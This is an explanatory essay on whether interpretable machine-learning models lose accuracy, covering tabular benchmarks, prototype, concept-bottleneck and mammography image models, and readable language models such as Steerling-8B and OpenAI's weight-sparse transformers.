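A lower relative error can matter a lot or very little in practice. For most two-way classification tasks, TabArena measures error as 1 minus the *AUC*. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case, such as a borrower who defaults, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.80 means the model puts 200 out of 1,000 such pairs in the wrong order.

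Erickson and colleagues list the results for each data set. These are some of the tuned models' scores from 2025:

| Data set | Measure | EBM | LightGBM | TabPFNv2 (pretrained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans | AUC (higher is better) | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Bankruptcy of Polish companies | AUC | 0.962 | 0.955 | 0.979 |
| Airline customer satisfaction | AUC | 0.986 | 0.995 | not run |
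| Coupons offered to drivers | AUC | 0.807 | 0.844 | 0.806 |
| Health insurance expenses | typical error (lower is better) | 4,500 | 4,525 | 4,650 |
| Noise from an aerofoil | typical error | 1.96 | 1.48 | 1.11 |

On the airline data, the EBM gets 14 pairs in 1,000 wrong and LightGBM gets 5. LightGBM's error is 64% lower, but the difference is only 9 pairs in 1,000. On the coupon data, the relative difference is only 19%, but the absolute difference is 37 pairs in 1,000. The EBM is probably accurate enough for an airline that wants to know which passengers were unhappy, but it might not be for a company that pays for every wasted coupon.

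The home equity data is the FICO credit data from the previous section. On it, the EBM ties with LightGBM and is within 2 pairs in 1,000 of TabPFNv2, so the similar results that Rudin and colleagues reported also appear under TabArena's stricter testing.

That result is fairly typical of two-way classification. Of the 30 data sets that TabArena scored by AUC, tuned LightGBM beat the tuned EBM on 22, tied on two and lost on six, with scores rounded to three decimal places. The median difference was 0.002, and the difference was 0.010 or less on 27 of the 30, which is too small to matter for many purposes.

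Regression is different. LightGBM had a lower error than the EBM on 12 of the 13 regression data sets, and the median difference was about 10%. The 2026 leaderboard shows the same split:

| Method | Classification: Elo | Classification: improvability | Regression: Elo | Regression: improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM, tuned | 1,268 | 22.7% | 1,105 | 16.9% |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1,375 | 20.0% | 1,451 | 11.2% |
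| Kumo-Tabular | 1,920 | 5.7% | 2,395 | 0.7% |

LightGBM's expected win rate against the EBM is about 65% in classification and 88% in regression. With only 13 regression data sets, these ratings are very uncertain, but their direction agrees with the individual results.

Noise may explain part of this. The EBM roughly matched LightGBM on insurance expenses, food delivery times and the prices of used Fiat 500s, which all depend on many things that the tables leave out. It did worst on the aerofoil, where the data comes from physical measurements, and on a protein structure data set, where LightGBM's error was 20% lower. But the pattern doesn't always hold, since Miami house prices also depend on many unrecorded things and LightGBM's error there was 18% lower.

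Interactions are another part of the explanation. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs lose performance on data dominated by interactions among many inputs, although they remain competitive on tabular data, particularly on small data sets. Adding pairwise terms doesn't always solve this. Suppose the alarm from the previous section should sound when an odd number of *three* valves are open, and each valve is open half the time, independently of the others. Knowing the state of any two valves still leaves a 50% chance that the alarm should sound. Every curve and heat map would be flat, so an EBM would do no better than chance, while a tree that splits on all three valves would always be right.

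### A tradeoff between kinds of model

Other researchers have looked for the tradeoff by scoring kinds of model for interpretability. One scale combines objective measures, such as the number of parameters, with people's rankings of how easy each kind of model is to understand. The kinds of model that were more interpretable on this scale predicted significantly worse.

This is compatible with Kruschel and colleagues' finding, because a correlation across many kinds of model can be strong even if one readable model does nearly as well as the black boxes. The same pattern appears in TabArena, where the tuned linear model, which is easier to read than an EBM, had an Elo of 949 and an improvability of 34.6% in 2026. On these measures, going from a linear model to an EBM improved performance more than going from an EBM to LightGBM. Someone who insists on a model simple enough to work out by hand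 may therefore lose much more accuracy than someone who accepts an EBM's page of curves.

### Are fixed data sets a fair test?

Rudin objects to comparing algorithms on fixed data because readable models help analysts find and fix mistakes. This objection applies to TabArena too. For example, if a clerk entered missing blood pressures as zero, a readable model's curve for blood pressure would have a strange jump at zero that a doctor would spot at once. A black box might learn the same mistake without anyone noticing, and score just as well on test data that contains it.

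In TabArena, people did much of this work before any models were compared. Erickson and colleagues removed data sets with leaks and found that earlier benchmarks had used different versions of supposedly the same data, sometimes with a different outcome to predict. The ranking doesn't measure whether a model would have helped to expose such problems. Erickson and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested every method on the columns as they found them, and that creating better columns could change the ranking.

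The objection supports using a readable model during development more clearly than it supports deploying one. Once the doctor has found the false zeros, the analyst can correct them and train a pretrained black-box model on the clean data, so that model benefits from the repair too. The readable model keeps an advantage if problems continue to appear after deployment, or if the black box has faults that the GAM's curves don't reveal. Neither the TabArena results nor Kruschel and colleagues' comparison measures the size of this advantage.

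A second reply is that curated data may be less noisy than the data analysts use in practice, which would exaggerate the black boxes' lead. The way Cheng and colleagues train their pretrained model gives this some support. They discard artificial tables whose outcomes are too hard to predict, and they warn that many real data sets resemble the discarded tables, so their model may do less well on data with a weak signal.

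Kumo-Tabular's developers also tested it on BeyondArena, a collection of 142 data sets that includes harder tasks, such as predicting later cases from earlier ones. Pretrained models led there too. Kumo-Tabular had an improvability of 7.8%, against 17.4% for ensembled LightGBM. So the pretrained models' lead over boosted trees doesn't depend on TabArena's simpler way of splitting the data. But the BeyondArena results include no EBM, so we can't tell from them whether a GAM would come closer to the black boxes on such tasks. Linear models remained far behind, at 30.1% when tuned.

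### Attempts to close the gap

The obvious way to improve a GAM is to give it better interactions, but choosing them is hard because the number of candidates grows quickly. The 23 inputs of the FICO data form 253 possible pairs and 1,771 possible triples, which is more plots than anyone would want to read. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using a large pretrained tabular model to identify which inputs interact. The resulting GAM remains readable.

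How far this can go depends on why the pretrained models are better. If most of their advantage on a data set comes from a few interactions, a GAM with the right terms could recover it, but a GAM that needed hundreds of small interactions would be unreadable. Pretraining may also help for reasons unrelated to interactions. A network trained on millions of tables has in effect learned what relationships in tables tend to look like, so it can predict better when a data set has few rows. A GAM fitted from scratch learns only from the rows in the data set, though it might gain some of this knowledge if an analyst fitted its curves to the network's predictions.

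The alternative is to make the pretrained models easier to inspect. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Biloš and colleagues, which examined the inner workings of several of these models and found that models with different designs make predictions in a similar and fairly simple way. The models compare the new case with known cases and rely on the closest matches. An analyst could then, at least in principle, list the past cases that most influenced a prediction. But the network computes similarity with millions of weights that nobody has translated into rules.

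## Does the finding hold for images?

A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, consists of about 150,000 numbers. Unlike the columns of a table, none of them means anything alone. If a bird sits slightly further to the left, most of the numbers change but the right answer doesn't. A curve showing how "sparrow" depends on the brightness of one pixel would be easy to read but useless. A model has to build features such as edges, textures and beaks, and then combine them into an answer.

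The layers of a neural network that turn pixels into features are called the *backbone*. The backbone typically produces a coarse grid, with a long list of numbers for each region of the photo. A much smaller *head* then computes a score for each category, usually as a weighted sum of these features.

Rudin and colleagues claimed in 2021 that many vision networks had become substantially more interpretable without losing accuracy, even on the hardest benchmarks. They inferred that an interpretable robotic surgeon need not be worse than a black-box one. Their claim about accuracy has since become more plausible, but a person can follow only some of the steps in these networks (see the first section).

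### Comparing parts with learned examples

ProtoPNet, which Rudin helped to develop in 2019, classifies a photo by comparing its parts with *prototypes*, each tied to a patch of a training photo:

1. The backbone turns the photo into a grid of features.
2. The model compares the features of every region with every prototype.
3. For each prototype, it keeps the highest similarity found anywhere in the photo.
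4. A weighted sum of these similarities gives the score for each category.

The model can then justify its choice of species by showing that this bird's head resembles a head in a training photo.

The early versions lost accuracy. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) compared them with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a standard black-box network, on photos of birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers. ProtoPNet scored 1.7 to 10.1 percentage points lower, while its successors scored higher on some data sets and lower on others. The paper's new design, also called OPAL, reserves five prototypes for each category in advance and makes all prototypes compete for each region of the image. It matched or beat the ordinary version of the same network in 39 of 45 tests, and its average gain was 2.9 points.

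A second prototype model suggests that some of this gain comes from weak opponents. Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, also used ConvNeXt-Tiny on four of the same data sets, but their black box was more accurate:

| Accuracy with ConvNeXt-Tiny | Birds | Cars | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box of Carretero and colleagues | 84.2% | 87.8% | 85.3% | 95.6% |
| OPAL | 85.6% | 90.3% | 86.9% | 96.1% |
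| Black box of Janusz and colleagues | 88.4% | 92.4% | 92.0% | 97.1% |
| ProtoQuant | 87.6% | 92.6% | 91.2% | 97.0% |

OPAL beats the black box in its own study on all four data sets but loses to the black box in the ProtoQuant study on all four. A readable model's apparent gain therefore depends on how well the researchers trained the black box it is compared with. The two teams trained their networks differently, so these results don't show that ProtoQuant is the better design. Still, in both studies the readable model either beats its matched black box or comes within about a point of it.

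Fine-grained data sets like these have at most 200 categories. ImageNet, the standard large test, has 1,000, and most prototype models did poorly on it. ProtoQuant leaves the backbone unchanged and replaces only the head. This lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 to 3 percentage points, depending on the backbone: from 80.9% to 77.9% with ResNet-50, from 84.1% to 82.9% with ConvNeXt-Large, and from 80.7% to 80.1% with a vision transformer.

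These models are harder to read than you would expect from the slogan "this looks like that". Janusz and colleagues' rule of thumb is ten prototypes per category, which would mean 10,000 for ImageNet. When they let each bird species use only its ten most important prototypes, accuracy on the bird photos fell from 87.8% to 67.2%, though further training raised it to 86.1%. The prototypes also often match more than one body part. ProtoQuant's averaged 0.47 on a purity scale where 1 means that a prototype always matches the same annotated part.

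### Adding up patches and aligning weights

BagNet, which Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced in 2019, uses a neural network to score each small patch of a photo separately for every category, then averages the scores across patches. A person can therefore trace a prediction to the patches that produced it, but cannot see why the network gave a patch its score.

Brendel and Bethge reported that their model, using patches of 33 by 33 pixels, had the right category among its five best guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet images (its *top-5 accuracy*). ResNet-50, the network they adapted, reaches about 93%. The loss is larger than ProtoQuant's, but the model does surprisingly well without using the arrangement of the patches.

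B-cos networks change the calculation inside every layer. An ordinary artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) gives the replacement as

output = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) × ŵᵀx.

Here x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights, and ŵ the same weights scaled to length 1. The cosine measures how closely the pattern of the inputs matches the pattern of the weights, and B is a setting above 1. Suppose B is 2 and the inputs have length 1. A perfect match gives an output of 1. If the angle between the inputs and the weights is 60 degrees, the cosine is 0.5 and the output is 0.25, whereas an ordinary neuron with the same scaled weights would give 0.5. Since only a close match produces a strong output, training pushes the weights to resemble the patterns they respond to.

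For any one photo, the cosines are just fixed numbers. Each layer then multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, and all the layers together amount to one matrix:

output = W(x) × x.

This gives the exact contribution of every pixel, and the contributions add up to the whole output because the network has no added constants. But W(x) is different for every photo, and finding it requires running the whole network. The method therefore explains each prediction but doesn't give a general rule that anyone could write down.

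*B-cos Networks* (2022) reported small accuracy losses on ImageNet for most networks, for example 1.1 points, and a gain for one. A B-cos version of ResNet-152 reached 80.2% accuracy in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023). In *B-cosification* (2024), Arya, Rao and colleagues converted networks that others had trained into B-cos networks, including CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions.

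### Predicting through named concepts

A *concept bottleneck* model first scores a photo for concepts that people can name, such as "curved beak", then predicts its category from those scores. If the model mistakes a straight beak for a curved one, a person should be able to correct that score and get a better prediction.

*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) reports one of the best results on the full ImageNet. The method finds recurring patterns in the features from CLIP's backbone, and a language model that can process images names each pattern from the photos that show it most strongly. For a new photo, the method rebuilds CLIP's features as a weighted sum of a few named patterns, discards the remainder, and predicts the category from that sum. It scored 84.5%, against 83.9% for an ordinary head on the same backbone. Across 11 data sets, the ordinary head averaged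 slightly higher, at 87.4% against 87.0%.

The tradeoff has almost disappeared in terms of accuracy alone. But a concept bottleneck model can be accurate even when its concepts are meaningless. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) gave one common type of bottleneck model random strings such as "yeoxs" as its concepts. It still scored more than 85% on a 100-category subset of ImageNet, as it did with terms from Roman law.

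This happens because both steps are linear. If f(x) stands for the features, this type of model computes its concept scores as W₁f(x) and its category scores as W₂W₁f(x). The product W₂W₁ is just another matrix, so the model can work like an ordinary head whatever its concepts are called. When Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step before the concepts, using random strings as concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points, so the choice of concepts now mattered. Sensible concepts then scored 85.5% with a ResNet-50 backbone, against 91.3% for an ordinary head. A stronger backbone narrowed the gap to 96.1% against 96.6%. The gap was much wider on photos of scenes with ResNet-50, at 35.4% against 47.3%.

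This algebra doesn't apply directly to Gong and colleagues' method, because choosing a few concepts for each photo is not a linear step. But their method picks the concept scores that best rebuild CLIP's features. If it rebuilds them closely, it will be about as accurate as a head trained on the original features, even if the concept names don't fit their patterns. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the names are right.

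### How concepts leak

*Concept leakage* occurs when a bottleneck passes on information that its named concepts do not carry. In a made-up example, two species both have curved beaks, but the network learns to score one 0.9 for "curved beak" and the other 0.8. A reader would take both scores to mean "yes", but the head can use the difference between them to distinguish the species.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as

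leakage = model's accuracy − best accuracy possible from the true concepts,

or zero if that is negative. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, estimated the second term for the usual test, a collection of 11,788 photos of 200 bird species. They trained several models to name the species from people's annotations of 112 concepts in each photo, without the photo itself. The best was right 37.5% of the time. A standard bottleneck trained on the same annotations reached 58%, and a more flexible kind, the *concept embedding model*, reached 68%.

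Leakage explains only part of the difference of 20 to 30 points. A single crowd worker annotated each photo, often with errors, and a yes-or-no label leaves out how curved a beak is. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37% as a rough reference and not a ceiling.

Their other tests help locate the extra information. Researchers usually train these models on one list of concepts per species, so a photo of a cardinal is labelled with its leg colour even if a branch hides the legs. The species lists agree with the annotations of individual photos only 82% of the time, yet bottlenecks match the lists about 95% of the time. To do that, they must recognise the species and fill in its typical concepts, whereas a bottleneck is meant to identify the concepts first and use them to predict the species.

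When Saralajew and colleagues replaced an ordinary backbone with BagNet, so that each concept score could depend only on one small patch, the species accuracy recoverable from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. With smaller patches it fell to 32% and then 16%, though the smallest sizes exaggerate the effect because they also make some real concepts harder to recognise. Even the patch model, when trained on the species lists, found its strongest evidence for a body concept near the body only 18% of the time, because the head is a better clue to the species.

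They also blurred the part of the bird that a concept described. In the concept embedding model, this lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. A person inspecting the scores would hardly notice that the part had been blurred.

Leakage measures can also fail to detect the problem. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored almost zero for leakage, but only because it predicts the category from the image rather than from its concepts. Some leakage may be acceptable if the list of concepts is incomplete and the user mainly wants accuracy, but the accuracy gained from leakage isn't evidence that readable concepts are sufficient.

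### A mammography model and its simplified version

Mirai is a neural network that estimates a woman's risk of developing breast cancer over the next one to five years from a screening mammogram. Its developers trained it on images from 56,786 patients, and it outperforms standard clinical risk models. In *AsymMirai* (2024), Donnelly, Moffett, Rudin and colleagues tried to find out how it works.

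They took mammograms and replaced the image of one breast with a mirror image of the other, so that the two sides matched exactly. Mirai then consistently predicted a low risk, even when the images showed lesions that needed action. This meant that it relied on differences between the left and right breast. The team built a simpler model, AsymMirai, around this idea:

1. Mirai's own backbone turns the four standard X-ray views into grids of features.
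2. AsymMirai calculates how much the left and right features differ at each location.
3. It finds the area with the largest difference from each of the two camera angles.
4. The average of these two differences is the risk score.

These steps replace a transformer, the complicated second half of Mirai. A radiologist can see the differences as a heat map on the mammogram, with a box around the area that determined the score.

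The team compared the models on patients from Emory University, using the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a patient who develops cancer above one who doesn't:

| Years ahead | AsymMirai | Mirai |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The difference in performance between Mirai and AsymMirai is unlikely to be due to chance at any horizon, according to the test that accounts for both models scoring the same patients. Donnelly and colleagues call the performance similar and point out that the confidence intervals overlap, but that comparison ignores the shared patients. At five years, AsymMirai puts about 50 more pairs in 1,000 in the wrong order than Mirai does. A coin toss would have an AUC of 0.5, so AsymMirai loses roughly a quarter of Mirai's advantage over guessing. That loss matters for a screening programme,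 though AsymMirai keeps most of the advantage with a single rule about asymmetry.

AsymMirai did much better, with a three-year AUC of 0.92, for 183 patients in whom it had highlighted nearly the same tissue at successive screenings. The result is promising, but the group is small and was selected using AsymMirai's own output, so the figure can't be compared with Mirai's 0.72 for all patients.

Benchmark scores don't measure how useful the heat maps were. In three patients who never developed cancer, the maps showed that AsymMirai had reacted to an implant missing from one view, to bad positioning and to harmless calcium deposits. Mirai ranked the patient with the implant correctly but also gave the other two high risks, and its score alone gave no way to notice the mistakes. This supports Rudin's argument that readable models make mistakes easier to find.

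Both models were also less accurate for African American patients than for white patients. At three years, AsymMirai's AUC was 0.63 for African American patients and 0.73 for white patients. Making the second half of the model readable did not remove this gap, which Donnelly and colleagues trace to the shared backbone. The backbone's training data included few African American patients.

### Which part became readable?

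Most of the designs above have the same limit as AsymMirai. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) notes that prototype models often use a pretrained black-box network to extract their features. ProtoQuant leaves its backbone's weights unchanged, and Gong and colleagues keep CLIP's backbone. BagNet restricts its network to individual image patches, but each patch still goes through many layers of learned weights.

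A programmer could write ProtoQuant's head in a few lines that compare the features with a stored list, keep the best matches and add them up. It would also be possible to prove that a higher prototype score can't lower the score of any category, because the weights in the last step are never negative. But the features come from a network such as ResNet-50, with about 25 million weights, and a proof about the head wouldn't establish that a prototype responds to beaks. When these models match a black box's accuracy, they show that the last step of recognition can be simple once a neural network has extracted the features, but not that the feature extraction can be written as code.

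The 2012 ImageNet contest came closest to a direct test of that. Until then, the leading systems used hand-designed features. One of the most popular, SIFT, divides a small patch into 16 cells and records how strongly the brightness of each cell changes in eight directions, giving 128 numbers. A person can read every step. The systems then summarised these numbers over the whole photo and trained a classifier on the summary. This is nearly the reverse of a prototype network, because the features were ordinary code and most of the learning came at the end.

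Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network, now known as AlexNet, that learned its features from the photos. Its top-5 error was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which combined several kinds of hand-designed features. AlexNet used some additional training photos, but without them its error was 16.4%. Vision researchers soon switched to learned features.

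Like many of the older systems, BagNet collects evidence from small patches and ignores how they are arranged. Its top-5 error with 33-pixel patches is 12.4%, less than half the runner-up's. The comparison is rough because BagNet also benefited from seven more years of progress in training, but it suggests that the main obstacle for the older systems was describing what is in each patch, rather than combining the evidence in a readable way.

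The contest compared learned features with hand-written ones. Nobody had tried to extract a trained network's features and rewrite them as a program, and an AI might find better code than the engineers of 2012 did. Still, hand-written features had been enough for Hoadley's credit scorecard, whereas for photographs, years of work on them left an error rate more than 1.5 times that of the first large network to compete.

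## Does it hold for language models?

Text is easier to interpret than the pixels of a photo because words already have meanings. But the method that works for tables, fitting one curve per input, would fail on text. A model that added up a separate score for each word would give "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score. A language model, like an image network, has to build its own features before it can predict well.

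The standard design, the *transformer*, builds them in layers. It splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. *Attention* copies information from one token's list to another's, and other steps process each list separately. The last layer produces a list called the *hidden state*, h. To predict a token, the output head compares h with a stored list W_y for each candidate token y:

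score(y) = h · W_y.

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A higher score gives the token a higher probability.

Two recent projects try to make different parts of this process readable. The start-up Guide Labs made the last step readable in a model with 8 billion parameters. OpenAI used much smaller models and tried to make the steps inside the network readable.

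### A layer of named concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the Guide Labs model, Steerling-8B, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They work for Guide Labs, so the results below are the company's own. Steerling-8B fills in hidden tokens in blocks of 64 instead of writing strictly from left to right, but it scores candidate tokens in the way just described.

A *concept module* sits between the last layer and the output head. It divides the hidden state into three parts:

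h = known + unknown + remainder.

The known part covers 33,732 named concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing". Each concept i has its own list of numbers, K_i, and the module uses h to estimate how active the concept is, as a number k_i between 0 and 1. The known part is the sum of all the k_i × K_i. The unknown part works the same way, but its 101,196 concepts are unnamed patterns that emerged during training. The remainder is whatever the first two parts do not reproduce.

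The score then splits in the same way:

score(y) = known · W_y + unknown · W_y + remainder · W_y.

Each named concept adds k_i × (K_i · W_y) to the score for a word y. In a made-up example, a football concept with an activity of 0.9, whose list has a product of 3 with the list for "goal", adds 2.7 to the score for "goal". This last step works like a credit scorecard, with concepts as the columns and the transformer filling in their values. The finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts per token, so a person could in principle read all the reasons.

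The module needed training labels, and no suitable collection existed. Guide Labs used a language model to tag 44 million short passages, merged the tags into concepts, and trained a smaller network to label the rest of the training text, about 11 billion passages in all. Training then penalised the module if its estimates differed from the labels, if the unknown part failed to capture what the known part left out, or if the two parts carried the same information.

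### What the exact split guarantees

The split is exact because Guide Labs defines the remainder as h minus the other two parts. The three parts therefore add up to h, and multiplying by W_y preserves the sum, so the module doesn't change the finished model's predictions unless someone edits a concept. It affects the model's abilities through training, where the extra penalties shape h and the procedure sometimes deletes the remainder so that the model relies on it less.

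The sum would be just as exact if every concept had a random list of numbers, because the remainder would make up the difference. An exact sum therefore doesn't show that the concepts are named correctly. The image models in the previous section had the same weakness, since they could predict well with "yeoxs" as a concept.

One of Guide Labs' experiments shows that this can happen in language models too. During most of training, the team replaced the module's estimates with the true labels half the time. In a smaller test model, they tried phasing out the labels early. The model's abilities didn't suffer, but its concepts matched their names less well. A language model rated how well each name fitted the tokens its concept favoured, and the average was about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for the version that kept the labels. Good predictions therefore aren't evidence that the names fit.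 The finished Steerling-8B scored 3.77 on the name ratings, so its names fit fairly well on average.

A better test is to turn a concept up and see whether the text changes accordingly. Another language model rated how strongly the chosen concept appeared in the text, from 0 to 2. Without intervention, text from an early version of the model scored 0.03. Asking for the concept in the prompt raised the score to 0.91, and turning up the concept directly raised it to 1.07. After further training that included such interventions, the score was 1.25. The named directions therefore affect what the model writes, but this doesn't show that the model uses them in line with their names when nobody intervenes. The directly controlled text was also less fluent than the prompted text.

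### How much of the prediction has a name?

To measure how much of a score comes from the concepts, Madsen and colleagues add the absolute values of its three parts and calculate the first two parts' share of the total. This share was 87.6% in the base model and 89.3% after training to follow instructions.

The figure combines known and unknown concepts, so parts without names account for at least 12.4% of the base model's score. Whatever the unknown concepts contribute adds to that share, and there are three unknown concepts for every known one.

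Ignoring the signs can also make the remainder look less important than it is. Suppose the known concepts add 5 to a score, the unknown concepts subtract 4, and the remainder adds 0.5. By this measure, the concepts account for 9 out of 9.5, or 95%. But the final score is 1.5, and the remainder contributes a third of it.

Guide Labs tried removing the remainder from a smaller model, which forces the share to 100%. On HellaSwag, a test that asks for the most plausible of four endings to a short text, accuracy fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost nearly half its advantage over guessing. The team decided to keep the remainder. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of readable designs, describes this kind of side channel as giving up some faithfulness to gain capability.

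### What the concepts cost

The concept module holds about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter transformer, but 4% in Steerling-8B. If the list of concepts stays the same, the share would be below 1% in the largest current models, because the module grows in proportion to the length of h, while the transformer grows faster than the square of that length. But Guide Labs hopes to move to millions of concepts, which would raise the share.

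To find out whether the module makes predictions worse, the team trained four kinds of model: an ordinary left-to-right transformer, a block-filling one like Steerling-8B, and a version of each with the module. They set four compute budgets for each kind, trained several sizes of model at each budget, and recorded the lowest loss. The loss measures how little probability the model gives to the correct tokens, so lower is better. They then fitted the curve

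lowest loss = a × (compute)^α.

For left-to-right models, α was −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it; for block-filling models, it was −0.053 and −0.072. Ten times as much compute therefore lowers a left-to-right model's loss by about 13% without the module and about 15% with it. Madsen and colleagues conclude that readability shifts the scaling curve by a small, fixed amount, so the penalty doesn't grow with scale.

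According to the paper, the smallest models with concepts spend most of their parameters on the concept list, so they start out unusually bad and then seem to improve unusually fast. This would explain why the curves, taken literally, imply that models with concepts would eventually overtake ordinary ones. It also makes it hard to tell how large the real offset is.

The paper describes the experiment as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets it lists cover less. The largest is 31 times the smallest for models with concepts and 17 times the smallest for models without. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these budgets, so it is a useful test of the trend. The team's best fit to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 and the real loss was 2.72. Roughly speaking, Steerling-8B gave correct tokens a probability 10% lower than predicted.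 That is a reasonable forecast over such a distance, but it concerns only models that have concepts. Measuring the cost at this size would take an ordinary 8-billion-parameter twin trained on the same text, and Guide Labs instead compared Steerling-8B with other developers' models:

| Model | Plausible endings (HellaSwag) | Knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
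| Steerling-8B | 70.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 76.0 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 75.4 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.1 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 81.2 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 70.5 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83.8 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Steerling-8B scores about 6 points, or roughly 10%, below the other six models' average of 57.8. According to the paper, those models used 2 to 16 times as much compute. All six are small open models from 2023 to 2025, far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

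The gap is larger on knowledge than in the average score. On MMLU, a broad exam with four answer choices per question, Steerling-8B trails four of the six models by 17 to 20 points, and its margin over guessing is only about half of theirs. The gap in the average also widens after instruction training. Steerling-8B then scored 33.6 on a different set of six tests, while five comparable models averaged 45.4.

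Readability can't account for all of these gaps. Steerling-8B was trained with less compute, and the team made mistakes that had little to do with concepts. They hid too many tokens late in training, which lowered the MMLU score, and included too little maths and code. On the other hand, Steerling-8B learned from newer and more carefully filtered web text than Llama 2 did, which gives it an advantage in that comparison. The results show that a model can have a readable last step and still be about as good as an ordinary small model from a few years earlier.

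### Removing almost all the connections

With Steerling-8B, we can see that a football concept was active, but not how the network computed that activation. The transformer that computes h is still a black box, and Madsen and colleagues write that "we do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable."

In November 2025, OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, an attempt to make that part interpretable. In an ordinary transformer, every neuron connects to every entry in a token's list, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) reasoned that this would be less likely if each neuron had only a few connections.

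After every update, their training procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix, whether positive or negative, and sets the rest to zero. It keeps nearly all the weights at first, then fewer and fewer over the first half of training. A weight set to zero can come back if a later update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is not zero. The procedure also allows only about a quarter of the neurons and other internal values to be active at a time.

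The team trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

They then looked for the *circuit* behind each task, meaning the smallest part of the network that can still do it:

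1. Attach an on/off switch to every neuron and to every point where a layer reads or writes an entry in a token's list.
2. When a switch is off, hold that value at its average over ordinary text, so it carries no information about the task.
3. Train the switches to keep the loss on the task low while leaving as few of them on as possible.
4. Stop at a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

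In the reverse test, the researchers switched off only the circuit, which badly damaged performance on the task. A sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of an ordinary model with the same overall loss on Python code.

### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. It works like this:

1. At the opening mark, one neuron becomes positive whether the mark is single or double. It detects that there is a quotation mark.
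2. Another neuron becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. It records the type.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head looks back for the token where the detector is high.
4. The head copies the type from that token to the current position, where a positive value favours a double mark and a negative value a single one.

The third step works because attention gives each earlier token a share proportional to e^(q × d), where d is the detector's value at that token and q is a constant. Suppose q × d is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at each of the 20 other tokens. Then the mark gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 20), or about 95% of the attention, and the head copies almost nothing else.

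A programmer could write the same rule in a line of Python that finds the opening mark and returns the same kind. Here, making the model readable comes close to converting it to code. Other researchers have replaced attention heads with short programs, as the next section describes.

A second circuit shows why someone might want to examine how a network works before copying it. The circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a list inside another list. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so a long nested list looks like a flat one.

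Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, and the full model did make it, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers could also fool the full model by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. A correct conventional program, which would add one at each opening bracket and subtract one at each closing bracket, would get both cases right and so perform better than the network on this small skill.

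These examples are the easy cases. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and studied them by hand, which took about a day each. The circuits also don't fully explain what their components do. The quotation circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine of them. The bracket circuit's six main components have 283 connections, and the team thinks the circuit would be hard to trace without already knowing the task. In more complex circuits, concepts are still spread across several neurons that also do other things.

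### The price of sparse weights

According to Gao and colleagues, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as an ordinary model of similar ability. It also remains difficult to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Steerling-8B has around a hundred times as many, or more.

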